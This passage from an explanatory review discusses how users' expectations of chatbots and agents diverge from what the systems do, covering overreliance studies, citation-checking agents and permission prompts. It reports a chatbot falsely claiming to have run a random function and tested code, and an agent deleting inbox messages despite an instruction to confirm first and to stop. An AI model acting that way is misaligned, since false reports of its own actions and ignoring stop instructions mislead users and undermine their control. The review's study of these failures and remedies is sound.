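Updates can also make a mistaken belief correct. Many chatbots can now open web pages, run programs and recall earlier sessions, and some can set reminders. Most of the mistaken requests that O'Brien and colleagues counted in WildChat would be reasonable today with the right product and settings.

Someone who correctly learned in 2023 that her chatbot could not open links may now expect too little of it. But she would also be wrong to conclude that every chatbot can now look things up whenever a search would help. A tool may be available only to subscribers, a temporary chat may not use the chatbot's memory, and a chatbot that can search may still answer from its training instead. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people tend to decide that a language model simply can or cannot do something.

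Answers have improved too. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old WildChat prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the share of failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the answers, and people may now ask harder questions, so current failure rates in everyday use could be higher. Even so, someone who gave up on chatbots in 2024 and still expects them to fail as often as they did then is probably much too pessimistic.

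In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, AI keeps improving and people judge it by what humans find easy or hard. They adopt it later than they should, then use it even for tasks that humans do better. A person could therefore go from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

### Why low trust can last

People often place little trust in imperfect automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic systems in which people relied more on the more reliable systems, but by less than the difference in reliability warranted. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be flawless, and so underestimate systems that make some errors. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, but the physicians using it classified only 81% correctly, so they must have overruled correct advice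 more often than they fixed incorrect advice.

The reluctance may be greater when decisions are serious. Qi and Wang cite a 2023 study by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions, but only 51% did for more serious ones. If the algorithm gives better advice, people are more likely to reject it when it could help them most.

Low trust can be harder to correct than high trust because people who stop using a good chatbot no longer see its answers, while people who rely on a bad one will probably run into some of its errors eventually. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study a related problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. If a machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor orders one, the result can show whether the machine was right, but if she overrules the machine, she may never find out. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can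 make better decisions than humans* points out that doctors who keep overruling a good machine don't necessarily dislike machines, because their situation may prevent them from learning how good it is.

A good track record may not persuade people either. Qi and Wang cite research in which patients thought their case was too unusual for an AI to assess properly. Such a patient can accept that the system was right about thousands of others and still see no reason to trust it with her own diagnosis.

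### Do rarer errors make users less watchful?

Expectations probably do correct themselves with use. People monitoring for a signal detect it less well the rarer it becomes and the longer they watch, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Dell'Acqua (2022), cited in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve.

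Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that watchfulness fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A larger study would need to confirm the pattern, because the 1-of-11 figure is based on six people and participants overall caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

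Experts can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the tendency to over-rely on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

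Less watchful users can still miss fewer errors if the model makes fewer. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user catches three-quarters of those, so she misses errors in 5% of all answers. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, she can miss errors in no more than 2% of answers, even if she stops checking.

People who already miss most errors can't become much less watchful. Participants in the programming experiment missed 61% of the hidden defects. If the agent had produced half as many defects, participants would have missed fewer even if they had stopped looking, since they would have missed at most 50% of the original number.

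This calculation treats every missed error as equally harmful. But someone who trusts a better agent may give it larger tasks, where a single missed error can do more damage. And if she has stopped checking, she may not notice when an update makes the agent worse at the work she gives it.

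## What narrows the gap?

A provider can make a system do what people expect or change their expectations to fit the system. If the mismatch remains, someone can check the output before it does harm. In the pharmacy example, the chatbot could have searched for the holiday hours, the screen could have shown that the chatbot had not searched, or the man could have phoned ahead.

A remedy should be judged by how it changes users' reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that appropriate reliance means both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. As an invented example, suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and users accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. If an alarming notice cuts both rates to 70%, users reject 4 more wrong answers but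 also 16 more right ones. If a remedy instead cut only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 50%, users would accept 8 fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones as before.

### Building what users expect

Developers can build what users expect only if they know what that is. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred these expectations from what people wrote after a chatbot's first reply. For example, someone who asks for cheaper hotels after seeing a travel plan probably expected the plan to suit a modest budget. In 12,000 conversations based on WildChat, users voiced 2.91 expectations on average.

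The researchers then asked six models to predict these expectations from the user's first message. With ten guesses per message, the strongest model predicted only about 40% of them. The models predicted expectations about organisation and presentation more often than those about practical use. When the models answered the messages, GPT-4o scored 2.72 out of 5 for meeting the expectations, and five small open models scored 2.00 to 2.69.

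The method makes low scores likely because it collects only expectations that an earlier reply failed to meet. Some follow-up messages may also express wishes that the user formed after reading the reply. All six models are old, so current ones may do better.

Li and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a second model reads the user's message and sends the main model a signal about what the user probably expects. This raised one small model's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50, but it requires running an extra model for each message. Ordinary training on replies that met the expectations had already raised the scores to 2.33 and 2.44, so the signal added little.

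Users could instead write down what they expect. The three models that Pochampally tested with written rules about when to ask scored between 97.3% and 100%. The score averages accuracy on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, so a model can't do well by always asking. All six errors were unnecessary questions.

Users seldom write such rules, probably because they don't notice that one is missing. Few people would think to add "and don't delete my other files" to a request to update page numbers. Writing rules also takes time, and people delegate to save time.

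People may put off the decision even when they are asked to set rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 people without software backgrounds chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This is understandable, since whether a purchase is welcome depends on the purchase, but the user still has to decide each case while the agent is working.

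A rule also needs something to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Software placed between the agent and its tools can block an action regardless of the model's output, but it must identify which tools can delete things. Yan built a filter that used a language model to classify tools by their descriptions. In a test that deliberately included ambiguous tools, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

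### Showing what the system can do and has done

Making a system's limits visible is often easier than changing the system. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that cues about these limits belong in the interface, not just in separate explanations. A search button can be greyed out when search is unavailable, but a chatbot may say it can search when it can't, because its statement is generated text.

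The same applies to signs of what a chatbot has done. O'Brien and colleagues describe a WildChat user who, during a chess-like game, asked the chatbot to choose the rook's moves by calling a random function. It replied, "The random function returned the number 3", but it could not run functions. When the user pressed it, it said that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". In another conversation, it claimed to have tested some code on a website. In both cases, a log written by the software that runs programs would have shown that no program had run.

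WildChat users rarely repeated requests that had visibly failed, which suggests that logs showing a chatbot's actions, such as searches, could help. But no published trial seems to have measured how these logs affect reliance on right and wrong answers. The logs require little more than screen space, though a user who sees that a chatbot has searched could wrongly assume that the whole answer came from the search.

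Researchers have also tried showing users what is happening inside the model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 246 people, who predicted how a chatbot would behave from its standing instructions and then judged its behaviour in a timed conversation. Showing them the model's internal activity made their judgements better calibrated. They were judging behaviour such as the chatbot's persona, so the trial doesn't show whether the display helps people spot false answers.

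### Setting expectations and training users

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways to prepare people for an imperfect system before they used it, in this case an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails: showing them how accurate it was, explaining how it worked with examples, and letting them adjust which kind of error it made more often. Such techniques helped people stay satisfied with the assistant and accept its flaws. But people who are satisfied with an imperfect assistant may still miss its errors.

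In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly. They assigned 604 people to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machines video explained how the models generate text. Participants then answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction.

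The videos had no clear effect on overall reliance, as all four groups agreed with the assistant 74–77% of the time. People who had watched the machines video were more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 57% of contradictory answers and 87% of consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all groups.

This extra caution could not help participants avoid wrong answers in the experiment, because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers. The main analysis also didn't test whether the videos changed reliance on right and wrong answers differently. The video could help more in ordinary use if wrong answers there contradict themselves more often than right ones do. The study measured only immediate effects, so it can't show how long any benefit lasts.

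Feedback on particular answers is better supported by evidence than general instruction, since it led participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues to rely more on the accurate assistant. Wording matched to the model's confidence also seems to help. Feedback requires someone who knows the right answers, so it suits workplaces where staff can practise on past cases. For everyone else, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest plain reports of how a model is likely to perform, since few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means for them.

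### Checking citations automatically

If people won't open the sources a chatbot cites, software might do it for them. At Princeton University, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested agents that check legal citations in the following steps:

1. The agent lists every case, quotation and claim about a ruling in an excerpt from a brief.
2. It looks up each case in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and can search the web if it finds nothing.
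3. If it finds the case, it opens the opinion, looks for the quotation and reads the passages that should support the claim.
4. It updates its list after each step, marking every item as correct, invented or pending.

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 model-written summaries of rulings, most of them wrong. On the part reserved for testing, an agent based on GPT-5 caught every invented case and every case name that didn't match its citation. It also caught 95% of altered quotations, 53% of wrong page numbers and 83% of misdescriptions of real rulings, a kind of error that also appeared in the *Farris* brief.

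The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, and the share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged but caught only 63% of the errors.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. The GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of them as errors, and an agent based on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Schwartz made the opposite mistake in *Mata* when he assumed that an invented case was real but missing from the database he used.

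Checking is also slow. The GPT-5 agent averaged 15 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts cited no more than two cases. It reached its 30-step limit in 30% of runs. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Liu and colleagues still suggest that providers build citation checks into free models and that courts consider screening filings automatically. They also call for free access to all court opinions, which would help people as well as software.

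Better access to sources would not solve the whole problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. A few of these pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84–88% of a small sample.

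When told to check that the cited page supported the claim, the models caught more of these errors but also raised more false alarms. There was a similar trade-off under the standard instructions. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 61% and wrongly flagged 35%.

An interface that puts a tick beside a citation should state what the software checked. If the software confirmed only that the case exists, a lawyer could easily take the tick to mean that the case supports the argument.

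### Asking before acting

The usual safeguard for agents is a confirmation step, where the software pauses for the user's approval before acting. Yan compared three ways of doing this with 113 people, including the 35 who set their own rules. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned tasks.

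| How permission worked | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for approval | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules decide | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

People who had set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they approved so many. Of the 148 that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when the software asked. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the original random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

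Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Even when the agent needed approval for every action, 88% of people let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The experiment also put no real money or files at risk, and it can't distinguish people who wanted an action from people who approved it without thinking.

Other evidence suggests that many people do approve without reading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people read or understood permission screens when installing software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A provider that treats each approval as a sign of what the user wants could therefore be mistaken.

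*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

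An agent can protect users better by asking for approval less often. Suppose it takes 100 actions, one of them harmful (the figures are invented). If it asks about all of them and the user properly reads one request in five, she has a 20% chance of catching the harmful one. If the software instead selects ten actions to ask about, with a 90% chance of including the harmful one, and she properly reads 80% of the requests, her chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

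Approval requests can also be more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings for actions that can't. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This saves time, but a user who approves a sensible plan may not foresee a harmful step in it.

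Keeping earlier versions of files, as Dropbox did for Baude, reduces the harm without requiring the user's attention. Backups take up storage, and they can't unsend an email. They must also be kept where the agent can't delete them, and Grigorev's and Crane's weren't.

### Which remedy suits which mismatch

Changing the system makes the most sense for expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as the expectation that a cited source exists. If people want different things, or the provider can't make the system reliable enough, the provider has to show users the system's limits. Checking is worth the effort when errors would be serious and someone can still catch them in time.

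| What the user wrongly assumes | Remedy that seems to fit best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is current | Search when the facts may have changed, and show the date of the source | Search can return old pages |
| The cited source exists | Look up every source before showing the answer | Databases have gaps |
| The source supports the claim | Read the source, using software to decide where to start | Software misses errors and raises false alarms |
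| The chatbot opened a page or ran a program | Show a log written by the software, not by the model | Users have to look at it |
| The agent won't do anything drastic | Keep backups, and ask only before steps that are hard to undo | Software may misjudge which steps those are |
| The agent knows the user's preferences | Ask short questions, and let users save the answers as rules | A saved rule may not fit the next case |
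| Success at one task means success at another | Give feedback on the tasks the user actually hands over | Someone has to know the right answers |
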